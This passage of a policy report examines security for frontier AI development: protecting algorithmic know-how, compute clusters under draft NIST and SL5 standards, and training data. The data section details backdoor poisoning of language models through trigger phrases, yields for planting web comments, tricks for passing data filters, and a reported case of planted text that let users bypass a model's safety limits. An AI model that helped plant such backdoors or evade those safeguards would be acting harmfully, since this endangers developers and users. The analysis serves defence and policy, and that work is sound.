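The argument for including algorithmic insights is that a better training method, once stolen, improves every model the thief trains afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model, which newer models will overtake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole methods two years ahead of its own would need about an eighth of the computing power to train a comparable model.

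RAND illustrates the point with the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using perhaps a tenth of the compute and budget, thanks in part to better algorithms. The budget comparison needs some care because DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. RAND does not present DeepSeek as a case of theft.

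A stolen training method is of little direct use to anyone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though the thief could sell it. The buyers and thieves who matter most are therefore large companies and states, and RAND's scale implies that only ISL4 or ISL5 would be likely to stop a capable state. The know-how that most needs protection is thus the most expensive to protect. Techniques applied after training are an exception, because many are cheap enough for a small group to use. Such a group could make a publicly available model more capable, perhaps in dangerous ways, and ISL3 might offer some protection against thieves of that kind.

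One argument against covering algorithms and engineering know-how is that they normally spread through publication and hiring. Researchers published the transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback, and others built on both. Some insights are also visible from outside the company. Once a company sells a model that reasons step by step before it answers, competitors know that the approach works and can try to reproduce it. Requiring the first company to guard the idea would then burden it for little benefit.

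Insights also lose value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some give an advantage for only weeks, while others may remain valuable for years. If methods improve as fast as the eight-month figure suggests, a thief who stops stealing soon falls behind. A shielded building takes years to complete, and a short-lived insight may be widely known by then, so the building makes sense only for a developer that expects to keep producing insights worth stealing. Even then, each secret needs an expiry date so that restricted material doesn't pile up after it stops mattering.

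Secrecy can also harm safety. A company that reviews everything its researchers publish can withhold a finding about a dangerous flaw along with a training secret, and outside researchers cannot check methods they are not allowed to see. RAND includes whistleblower protection at ISL2, which gives employees a way to raise concerns but does not let outsiders repeat an experiment.

These objections are strong for ideas that are visible in the product, close to publication or soon out of date, but weak for the theft of a detailed, unpublished training recipe that a well-equipped rival could use for several generations of models. A rule can separate these cases based on how long an insight is likely to stay valuable, whether outsiders could infer it, how easily it transfers to other models, and whether it makes a dangerous capability easier to achieve.

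The developer can't be the only judge of what to classify, because almost any leak of a general improvement hurts its business, which gives it a reason to classify too much. RAND considers it an open question whether the spread of such improvements harms society. Companies already have a commercial motive to guard their methods, so a security law should add obligations only where a leak would endanger people outside the company.

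### Documents and what people remember

A rule can require a developer to label a document, limit who opens it, record each copy and delete it when it is no longer needed. What a researcher remembers can't be labeled or logged, so a rule can protect it only by acting on the researcher, through training, confidentiality agreements, travel rules and reviews of what they publish.

The theft charges in the US Department of Justice's indictment of Ding extend to anyone who communicates or conveys a trade secret without authority, so a person who recites one from memory may commit the same crime as a person who uploads it. But recitation would be harder to prove. The case against Ding rested on uploads, cloud accounts and the documents found in them. If he had studied the designs and described them to a new employer in conversation, there would have been no files for Google to find.

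An earlier case at Google shows the same limit. Anthony Levandowski helped lead its self-driving car project, left in early 2016 to found a self-driving truck company, and soon sold that company to Uber for $680 million. Prosecutors charged him with 33 counts of trade secret theft over files he had downloaded before he left. He pleaded guilty to one count and was sentenced to 18 months in prison. His lawyers said there was never any evidence that he had used Google's secrets at Uber, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google exec sent to prison for stealing robocar secrets*. The charges were based on the files, but he also left with years of experience on the project, much of which he was presumably free to use.

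Employment law protects this kind of movement. California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a court bar someone from disclosing a secret, but not from taking a new job. Any conditions the court puts on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows. Ding's contract with Google, as the US Department of Justice describes it, had similar limits. It required him to keep secrets, return documents when he left and avoid conflicting work while Google employed him.

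Information qualifies as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, which is why the indictment describes Google's guards, badges and logs over several paragraphs. Labels and access limits that a security rule requires would therefore also help a developer in court. But neither labels nor a lawsuit can separate a protected technique from the general skill of a researcher who has used it every day for three years.

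A developer's best opportunity to protect what employees remember comes before they leave. It can limit how much each employee learns, and use exit procedures to recover devices and remind people what they have promised to keep secret. Under full ISL5 compartments, a departing researcher should know the contents of only one top compartment. But the same limit stops researchers from combining the contents of different top compartments, which would have led to some new insights.

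## Compute clusters: the draft SL5 standard and the gaps in data-centre standards

A company can secure a compute cluster more easily than it can secure what its engineers remember. It is harder to decide what protection each part of the cluster needs, because control of some parts lets an attacker copy the model, while control of others allows little more than switching it off.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from NIST, divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone contains the accelerators (chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do a model's arithmetic) and the fast network between them. The storage zone holds datasets and checkpoints. Users' requests and outside data enter through the access zone, and administrators run the whole system from the management zone. The draft leaves the building, power, cooling, supply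 chain and personnel to a separate effort, although an attacker could use any of them.

### What each part exposes

| Part | Theft of weights | Sabotage of a model | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and their memory | Yes, because chips ordinarily compute on unencrypted weights | Yes, through altered code or memory | Yes |
| Internal network | Yes, if someone taps or reroutes it | Yes, through altered updates | Yes |
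| Management controllers | Indirectly, through control of the servers | Yes | Yes, across many servers at once |
| Firmware | Indirectly, by disabling other protections | Yes | Yes |
| Checkpoint storage | Yes, as complete copies | Yes, if training restarts from an altered copy | Yes, as lost training time |
| Building | Indirectly, through physical access or leaked signals | Indirectly | Yes |
| Power and cooling | Very little | Very little | Yes |

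Each server has a small separate processor on its motherboard, the baseboard management controller, which lets an administrator remotely restart the server, change how it starts up or install firmware. The controller runs independently of the server's operating system, so security software on the server may not detect what it does. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker who takes over a controller may be able to plant code in the start-up firmware, where it can survive wiping the operating system and replacing the hard drive.

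Checkpoints contain the training process's working data as well as the weights, so they are much larger than the finished model. Rack2Cloud, an engineering blog, calculates that a model with 175 billion weights takes up about 350 gigabytes and its checkpoint 2.8 terabytes. The extra size slows down a thief who wants to continue the training, but one who only wants to run the model can take just the weights.

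Sabotage may be hard to tell from ordinary breakdowns, because there will usually be an innocent explanation for a damaged model. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that some defective chips return wrong answers without any error message. They also cite research in which an attack on a GPU's memory made a model much less accurate.

Power and cooling come closest to affecting only availability. Electrical lines can leak traces of a computation, but an attacker is unlikely to copy a whole model that way. Slow repairs are the greater worry. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a warning that China, which makes most generators and transformers, could quietly delay replacements after an attack. This is a prediction, but it is a reason to store spare parts, which a rule written only against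 theft would not require. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* goes further and urges governments to find out which key components come from China and move their production to more trusted places.

### What existing standards miss

Companies that run data centres already follow security standards, and a legislator might hope simply to refer to one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), published by a US think tank in February, compares the most widely used ones with the way training clusters work. They include:

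- four NIST documents: the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, SP 800-171 (for contractors that hold sensitive government information) and the AI Risk Management Framework
- ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security
- SOC 2, an audit scheme for service companies
- the control matrices of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body

The Foundation limits its analysis to data centres that have one owner and one user and that train frontier models. It warns that the problem grows quickly once other owners, chips and uses are included, so its findings apply less directly to a cluster that serves customers or that a developer rents.

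Its main conclusion is that these standards were not written with AI training in mind, though many of their controls still apply. The most important gap for scope is in how the standards define critical data. The Foundation for American Innovation wants them to include model weights, checkpoints and training runs in that definition. ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company decide which parts of its business a certificate covers, so a frontier developer could hold a valid certificate that excludes its checkpoint storage.

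The other gaps concern specific parts of the cluster. The standards give too little guidance on protecting checkpoints from copying and tampering. They don't account for how far a break-in can spread through the management systems, which the Foundation would treat as the most sensitive network on the site. Accelerators, network cards and switches run firmware that the owner has to trust, and with so few suppliers, buyers have little power to demand changes. The standards also rarely require adequate protection against emanations, the electrical and radio signals that equipment gives off, except at sites that handle classified material.

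Responding to an attack is also harder in a compute cluster than in an office. Disconnecting a suspicious laptop interrupts one person's work, but disconnecting a suspicious server during training may stop the whole run. The security team therefore has to weigh a possible intrusion against the loss of expensive computing time. The Foundation recommends preparing for these decisions with response plans for weight theft, poisoned checkpoints and manipulated training data.

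It would fill the gaps with overlays like those NIST is developing, starting from SP 800-53's "high-impact" baseline. In its outline for an overlay on predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation has adopted only the moderate baseline. That may suit predictive AI, but a legislator who borrowed the overlay for frontier training would start from a lower baseline than the Foundation advises. Guo and Tomlinson confirm that there are gaps, having found no established standards specifically for the security of AI data centres.

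### Why office inspection fails at cluster speeds

Office networks put most of their defences at the edge. Traffic going in or out passes through a device that checks each packet of data for known signs of an attack and blocks anything suspicious. This can add a delay of a few thousandths of a second, which doesn't matter for office work.

Most of the traffic in a training cluster stays inside the cluster. Each accelerator processes a share of the data, then exchanges results with the others so that they can update the model together before the next step. According to AFL Hyperscale's *Architecting AI at Scale* (2026), a supplier's white paper, training networks commonly run at 400 gigabits a second per port, and some now run at 800. The one-terabyte model in the section on model weights would cross a 400-gigabit port in 20 seconds. Equipment that inspected all the traffic in a cluster with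 10,000 such ports would have to handle up to four million gigabits a second.

Accuracy matters as much as speed for devices that inspect cluster traffic. Dell's *Understanding LLM GPUs Clusters Fabrics Traffic For Networkers* explains that a single slow stream or one unnoticed packet loss can hold up a job across thousands of GPUs. An inspection device that wrongly blocked one packet could therefore cause the kind of delay an attacker might want. Many clusters also let one machine read or write another's memory directly, which gives security software on the servers less to observe.

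A theft would also be hard to recognise by inspecting traffic. Most of the traffic is long streams of numbers, and training normally involves moving weights between servers, so the first step of a theft could look exactly like ordinary training.

Akamai, a security vendor, promotes a partial solution: specialised processors on the network path that enforce security policies at full speed. These could stop a server from contacting machines it has no reason to reach, but would be less help if an attacker took over a server that has permission to receive the weights. A rule requiring developers to inspect all internal traffic would therefore use a great deal of computing time and might still miss the theft. Controlling which programs run near the weights and how much data can leave is more practical.

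### Two zones in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues build their draft standard around those two controls. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 to make RAND's highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1 appeared in March 2026 and contains 43 controls in 10 families, written as an overlay on SP 800-53. The standard is meant to protect against attackers whose operations are comparable to those of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the support of a state.

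The 43 controls, 14 of which deal with buying equipment and managing suppliers, are only part of a standard. Thiergart and colleagues began with measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chip designs, and expect developers to add most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The Task Force wants a developer to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the slow work is already done.

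Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft SL5 standard, though according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse it. NIST (2026) also put the draft on the agenda of its data-centre security workshop in July, alongside RAND's SL3 work, but no regulator enforces the draft.

The design divides a developer's most sensitive systems into two zones. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. Researchers use it to write code and run experiments. The weight enclaves are inside it and contain every system that needs direct access to the protected weights to train, run or fine-tune a model or study its internal workings. The rest of the company, including the models it considers lower-risk, can stay outside both zones.

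Software rules are much stricter in the enclaves than in the wider network. In the enclaves, every program must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs, and nobody may write and run code interactively. In the wider network, developers may run code without full human review, but only in a confined environment with few privileges.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer whose AI systems do much of its research. The protected model would run in the enclave and write a plan for an experiment. The plan would cross the boundary as a small file, and a less capable model could turn it into code and run it in the wider network, so the large volume of experimental work would never have access to the protected model's weights.

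Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and the limit holds even if an attacker has defeated all the monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues suggest shrinking the output so that the enclave can still do useful work under the limit, for example by deleting the model's intermediate reasoning and sending only results. They have not chosen a number for the limit, which would depend on the model's size and the threat.

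### What the design saves and what it still costs

The two zones avoid part of the burden of the 2023 proposal, which applied one list of strict practices to everyone and everything in its scope. With two zones, the rules that slow work the most apply only where a program could read the weights, so a researcher testing a new idea on a small model can change the code and rerun it the same afternoon.

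An enclave allows few programs but can take up a lot of floor space. Training a model requires constant access to its weights, so the whole training cluster, perhaps tens of thousands of accelerators, belongs inside the enclave. The draft also requires shielded racks for the enclave systems that process protected models. The racks are specified to reduce escaping signals by 100 decibels, which cuts the signals' power by a factor of ten billion. The draft leaves open whether the racks need the full reduction.

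An enclave would also make work less convenient for people who need the weights. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, often look at one result and immediately try something else. In an enclave, each new script would have to be tested and signed first. Some of this research is meant to find dangerous behaviour, so the delay could harm safety as well as cost money.

The single-site rule may be the most expensive. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and developers may not connect enclaves directly by network. Guo and Tomlinson note that companies train across several data centres to get round power and cooling limits at any single site, and that Microsoft links distant sites with its own fibre-optic cables. If a model has one trillion weights and each update to a weight takes two bytes, a full set of updates would need about 23 days to leave an enclave at one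 megabyte a second. Ordinary training exchanges updates continually.

The draft suggests a speculative alternative, which is to carry encrypted drives between sites once a day. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule might make distributed training infeasible, and ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough to justify relaxing it.

Outside the enclaves, the draft standard mainly relaxes the software requirements. Anything connected to the SL5 Network must still be in a "Red Zone", a room built to an applicable subset of the rules for US intelligence facilities. These rooms normally have no windows, and they allow no wireless devices. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that control access. A developer can put such rooms in a city office, but putting one in every researcher's home would be impractical.

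The draft's staffing rule also undercuts the division. It sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, with the highest for custodians of the weights. Only people at that level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Someone who works in the wider network but never touches the weights would therefore need the highest clearance or a constant escort. If a later version keeps this rule, the number of people under the strictest vetting will depend on who enters the Red Zone, and the small enclaves will do little to reduce it.

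Some of the requirements also go beyond what available hardware can do. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that provide confidential computing without help from the server around them. They point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. Chipmakers have to build in such features before manufacturing starts, so a developer that waits for a law to take effect will be too late.

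### Proposals for a national programme

Companies may have little reason to pay for all this. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI companies underinvest in security because others bear much of the harm from security failures. For example, a foreign state might hide a back door in a model for use in a future war without affecting the developer's profits in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't.

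Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year US programme led from the White House. It would cover hardware, software, people, buildings and shared services. The government would help chipmakers adopt protections against tampering, map the supply chain and perhaps hold reserves of critical components. Intelligence agencies would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them, both from outside and with insider passwords.

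For data centres, he would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. Full-scale centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and operate them through public-private partnerships, much as it does the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The SL5 Task Force instead prepares the developers themselves to reach SL5.

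Both approaches aim to make SL5 available without requiring anyone to use it yet. This keeps the immediate burden down, but the delay is risky. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* expects that, without a change of course, AI systems will cross thresholds for automating AI research before any developer reaches SL5. But RAND warns in its work on governing AI security that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and shut out small firms. The case for public money is strongest for things no single company can easily provide, such as new chip protections and tests by intelligence agencies.

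### A cluster that trains a frontier model

A developer-owned training cluster is the easiest case, because the 2023 proposal, the Foundation's analysis and the SL5 draft all cover it. The cluster holds the weights, the training code and a growing set of checkpoints, so every row of the table matters. The developer can carry nearly all of the duty because it owns the site and decides what runs there.

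The SL5 draft still depends on suppliers, so it has developers write security requirements into contracts, which the main contractors must then pass on to their subcontractors. This works for a company that installs cooling equipment and wants the job, but less well with a chipmaker that can't meet demand and could sell to other customers instead. A legislator who requires secure accelerators would have to bind chipmakers directly or make the duty start only when such chips are on sale.

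The developer also can't defend its site against a foreign military attack, such as the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. A rule can fairly require the developer to keep spare parts, back up its power and store checkpoints elsewhere, but it would be unreasonable to make a private company liable for failing to stop such an attack.

### A cluster that serves customers

The 2023 list leaves out serving clusters, though they hold complete copies of the weights and receive requests from strangers. Attackers can flood them with demanding requests to slow or stop the service, or collect a model's answers to train an imitation of it. Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording requests and answers to detect such copying. Interruptions also matter more as other organisations depend more on the models. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that a failure in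 the data centres behind federal AI systems could put vital national functions at risk.

The SL5 draft doesn't solve the problem either. Its network is for a developer's internal use of a model, and the public can't reach any part of it. To sell access to a protected model over the internet, a developer must therefore run a copy somewhere less secure, and attackers would target that copy. The developer also decides how capable a model must be to need SL5 protection. It would have a commercial reason to set that threshold high, so a law should not leave the choice to the developer alone.

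Limiting outgoing data is also less effective here. If one site sends ten words a second to each of one million people, it sends out about 60 megabytes a second. At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave in under five hours, compared with 12 days in the earlier example. Dividing the service among many small sites would allow a lower limit at each, but it would also create more copies of the model to guard. RAND's SL5 data-centre design would not solve this problem for a popular chatbot, since RAND does not recommend it for general use.

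The developer should be responsible for the weights and the software that handles requests, even if it has less to fear from tampering with a training run. Whoever operates the buildings, often a different company, should be responsible for keeping them running.

### A cluster rented from a cloud provider

When a developer rents a compute cluster, it chooses the training code and owns the weights, while the cloud provider owns the servers, the management controllers and the building. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma", in which users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their models, and operators have to protect the data centre from harmful code that customers might run.

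Sharing hardware creates risks that a developer doesn't face in its own building. If the provider fails to clear a GPU's memory properly, the next customer may find remnants of the last one's data. A customer that rents a whole server might be able to leave hidden firmware on it before a developer rents it. The provider can check for this between customers, but the developer may have no way to inspect the firmware.

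A rule that binds only frontier developers would not cover a provider that only rents out clusters, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft appear on the 2023 list as developers. The legislator could make the developer responsible and expect it to get contractual promises from the provider. A small developer might struggle to get those promises from a much larger company, and could not easily check that the provider was keeping them.

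A better rule would assign each duty to the company that controls the relevant part. The developer would protect the encryption keys, its code and its staff's accounts. The provider would secure the management network, check firmware between customers and control who enters the building. The provider may not know which customer is training a frontier model, so the developer would have to tell it before the run begins. Each would also have to warn the other of a breach. The section on civil law examines the European Union's duty on physical infrastructure, which is relevant to how these duties are divided.

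Better chips could shift some of the provider's duties. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that can prove which chip they are and which firmware they are running before a developer sends them any weights. Combined with confidential computing, this would greatly reduce how many of the provider's staff a developer has to trust. The provider would still control the electricity and cooling. The developer's best protection against losing those is a recent checkpoint at another site, which then needs guarding too.

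## Training data: poisoning experiments and breaches at data suppliers

A developer can secure its compute cluster and still train a compromised model if someone has tampered with the training data. Much of that data comes from people the developer doesn't know: those who write web pages, publishers who license text, and specialists whom suppliers hire to write practice tasks. Attackers may tamper with the data to change what the model does, or copy it to learn the developer's methods, obtain personal information or get expensive expert work for free.

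Tampering and theft call for different controls. Keeping a copy of public web text secret achieves almost nothing because anyone can download the same text, but anyone can also publish a page meant to mislead a model. Encryption, which the 2023 proposal recommends, protects data after the developer has collected it, so it doesn't help if a page was poisoned earlier.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish two aims of tampering. Sabotage makes a model worse at its tasks, which ordinary performance tests can detect fairly easily. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, for instance through a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A developer that doesn't know the trigger could test the model for months without setting it off.

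### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute).

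Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase. A successful attack would make the model write normally until it met the phrase, then produce gibberish. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

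In smaller tests of other behaviours, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. The researchers trained one existing model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also fine-tuned two others (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. In one fine-tuning test, the result held when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

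These experiments do not show that 250 documents would compromise a frontier model. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says in its account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or for more harmful behaviours. Gibberish was a convenient choice because the researchers could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers apply later, and in the German test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle.

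### How much planted text gets through

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the size of that obstacle for one route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in archived pages with their own text and ran the pages through a public data-cleaning process. The archive was Common Crawl, a free collection of web pages from which many training datasets start. They found that:

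- 3.4% of the pages had comments
- software that extracts a page's text kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time
- filters for language and quality then kept 5.5% of the pages that remained

Multiplying these three probabilities (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page puts a planted comment into the training data. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would need to try about 190,000, which is feasible with automated posting. No planted advertisements got into the data, because crawlers such as Common Crawl's don't save ad text.

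But an attacker would probably need more than 190,000 attempts. The poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, or about 50 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match the experiment's total, which would take more than six million attempts. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish kind of poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims.

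They also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the rise was only 2.6 points. The smallest model kept much more of the bias. This is mildly reassuring about larger models, though 1.3 billion parameters is very small by frontier standards.

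Some opponents of AI already run tools that feed bad data to crawlers. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for the output of such tools and found 564 distinct documents from the first half of 2026. Most were nonsense from tools designed to waste a crawler's time. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, a service that generates plausible text and code containing deliberate errors. The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset, and found one page of nonsense among more than 443 million documents. They trained no models on any of this material, so its effect is unknown.

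Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025, someone known as Pliny the Liberator reportedly planted text in public code repositories and DeepSeek's R1 model trained on it, which let users bypass the model's safety limits. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote.

### Filters that check form

A widely known public filtering process passed 93.6% of the code from the Poison Fountain service, even though Zhang and colleagues found errors in 66.5% of the code documents in a sample they checked by hand. The process passed 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. It checks whether a file looks like normal code but doesn't test whether the code works.

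Results for Poison Fountain's text ranged from 0.1% to 50.8% across three public filtering processes. These processes removed the text mostly because it resembled technical documentation, and they also removed genuine documentation. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues imitated another tool's pages. One process passed 16.4% of the imitations when their paragraphs lacked final full stops and 91.9% when they had them. Developers' private filters may be better, but the researchers had no access to them.

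Conversations are no easier to screen. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports a test of three content filters on 2,000 poisoned dialogues. Two filters removed none, and the third removed fewer than 1%. A filter for offensive content would also miss innocent-looking examples, which can weaken a model's safety training, according to earlier evidence cited in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026).

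Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether content is correct or where it came from. Correctness is hard to check automatically. They gave six language models the same criteria as their human reviewers, and the models' judgements agreed with the reviewers' much less than the reviewers agreed with one another.

Checking the source looks more practical. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new comments. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep auditable records of the data they used and its sources. If a source turns out to be poisoned, these records let the developer find everything else that came from it, though they don't prove that any document is safe. The developer may still have to retrain the model, since deleting poisoned documents does not remove what the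 model learned from them.

Data poisoning is not yet near the top of the field's agenda. None of the top ten priorities in the survey by Gekker and colleagues deals specifically with training data, which appears only as one of several things that secure hardware should protect. This ranking is defensible because there is little evidence so far of harm to a frontier model, but it is also a reason to start with duties that take little effort, such as record-keeping.

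### The breach at Mercor

Training data can also be stolen, and by early April 2026 one supplier, Mercor, had confirmed a breach. The start-up, valued at $10 billion, recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature to help produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that the breach was linked to LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI services. A hacking group, TeamPCP, had hidden code in LiteLLM to collect passwords and other credentials. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

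The amount of data stolen is uncertain. According to Nolan, Mercor confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data, but did not answer specific questions about what the hackers claimed to have. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the breach had also exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) lists AI training information as exposed, but an AI system generated that summary, so it adds little evidence.

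Developers still took the risk seriously. Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026), which repeats a report by WIRED. According to Benzinga, OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its proprietary datasets, and said its users' data was unaffected. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also investigating and that a class action over the breach involved more than 40,000 people. Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack* reported that some contractors assigned to Meta's projects could not log hours during the pause.

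If the thieves did get developers' data, they got it from a supplier that had been exposed by one of its own software suppliers. Excellent security on the premises of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would not have been enough to prevent this. A rule that covers training data only on a developer's own systems would therefore miss some of the data most worth stealing.

### The people who write the data

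A specialist who writes tasks for a model can see part of what the developer wants it to learn and also influences what it learns, so the same person could leak data or poison it. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though they add that researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have studied web poisoning. They cite an earlier attack on a language model that needed as few as 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples, which one determined worker could write.

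The 2023 list doesn't cover these workers because they are contractors, and vetting all of them as strictly as a developer vets its own engineers would be expensive. If even a fraction of the people in the Mercor lawsuit wrote tasks, one supplier would have thousands to screen, many of whom might work on only one short project.

Limiting what each worker can see and change would cost less. A supplier can show people only their own assignments, without the customer's name, and keep each customer's projects on separate systems. It can delete its copies once the customer has received the work. To guard against poisoning, it can record who wrote each example, have a second person review it, and cap how many examples one person contributes to a dataset. The cap is useful because the experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. It would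 not stop workers who cooperate, so the developer should also test the data it receives. The section on non-technical staff discusses other contractors with access to a developer's systems.

### Seven classes of data

"Training data" covers material with very different risks. The table sorts this material by whether loss or tampering would do enough harm to justify a legal duty, leaving aside business reasons for protecting it. It includes filters because they determine what a model is trained on, though they are not strictly training data.

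| Class | Duty of secrecy | Duty of integrity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | No | Yes | Anyone can copy it, and anyone can write it |
| Licensed text | No | No, beyond checking that files arrive unaltered | The publisher is known, and its contract already limits copying |
| Expert-written tasks | Yes | Yes | They can reveal a developer's plans, and a few authors can affect the model |
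| User conversations | Yes, for privacy | Yes, if used for training | They contain personal details, and any user can write something misleading |
| Synthetic data (written by models) | Only if it would help a rival copy an unreleased model | Yes | It can carry over poison from the text or model behind it |
| Filters | Yes, for exact settings | Yes | An attacker who knows the settings can write text that passes |
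| Hazardous material removed from training | Yes | Only to keep it out of training | A sorted collection saves a malicious user the work of searching |

The case for keeping filters secret is the most debatable. Banerjee and Aarne imagine foreign agents who break into a developer, study its filters and then flood public code repositories with data that will pass them. The full-stop result makes this plausible, because anyone who can run a filter can find such a trick by trial and error. Graf and colleagues warn that projects that publish their data and filters may help attackers in the same way, though they say nobody has measured how much. But researchers could find these weaknesses only because the filters were public. A rule could protect the exact settings a frontier developer uses and still let it publish its general method and test results.

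Protecting filters against tampering is less controversial and probably cheaper. A filter is small compared with the data it sorts, but an employee who secretly changes it could let in a lot of bad text. Requiring a second person to approve each change would cost little.

Hazardous material needs different treatment from other training data. Suppose a developer removes instructions for making biological weapons from millions of web pages. The instructions were already public, but the developer now has them all in one place, labelled as dangerous. The simplest rule would require deleting this collection. If the developer needs some of it to test its filters, it should keep that part where few people can reach it.

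If user conversations were stolen, the main victims would be the users, whether or not the model is dangerous. The duty to protect conversations from theft therefore fits naturally in privacy law, and a frontier security rule can refer to that law without duplicating it. The security rule would still need to address poisoning, because a developer that trains on conversations is accepting text from strangers, as it does when it collects web pages.

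### What a narrower duty could say

A single duty to protect "training data" would apply to every row of the table. So would a duty to protect "data used in the development" of a model, a phrase the next section examines. If regulators read such a duty as requiring secrecy, researchers would need special permission to open text that anyone can download. If they read it as requiring verification of every document, the work would be impossible to do by hand. At one minute each, the 443 million documents in the searched part of FineWeb would take one person about 3,700 working years, and that person might still miss a well-written poisoned document.

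Banerjee and Aarne limit their proposals to frontier systems so that smaller research projects avoid needless costs. This narrows the set of developers but not the set of data. A rule could narrow the data as well by imposing four duties on anyone who trains a frontier model:

- *Keep records.* Record the source of each dataset, when it was collected and how it was changed, in enough detail to find everything that came from a given source.
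- *Control changes.* After collection, let nobody alter a dataset or filter without a log entry and a second person's approval.
- *Keep some data secret.* Restrict access to unpublished expert-written tasks, user conversations, synthetic data that would help a rival copy an unreleased model, exact filter settings and hazardous material removed from training.
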